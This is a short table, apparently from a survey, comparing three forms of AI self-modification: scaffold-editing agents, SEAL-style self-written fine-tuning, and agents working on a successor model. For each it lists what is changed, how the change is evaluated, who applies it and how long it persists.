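| Scaffold-editing agent | Code, prompts and tools | Benchmark scores | The agent writes the edit, and an outer program tests and stores it | It persists in the code. There is moderate evidence that better agents make better edits |
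| SEAL | Weights, through an adapter | Accuracy on supplied questions or puzzles | A fine-tuning program, using data or settings that the model wrote | It persists while the new weights are in use, but later updates erode it. The outer loop improves the writing of self-edits, with shrinking gains |
| Agent working on a successor | The successor's training code, data or design, and through them its weights | Experiments, benchmarks and people's judgement | Engineers and training programs | It persists in the successor, which may be better at the same research. The agent's own weights stay the same |
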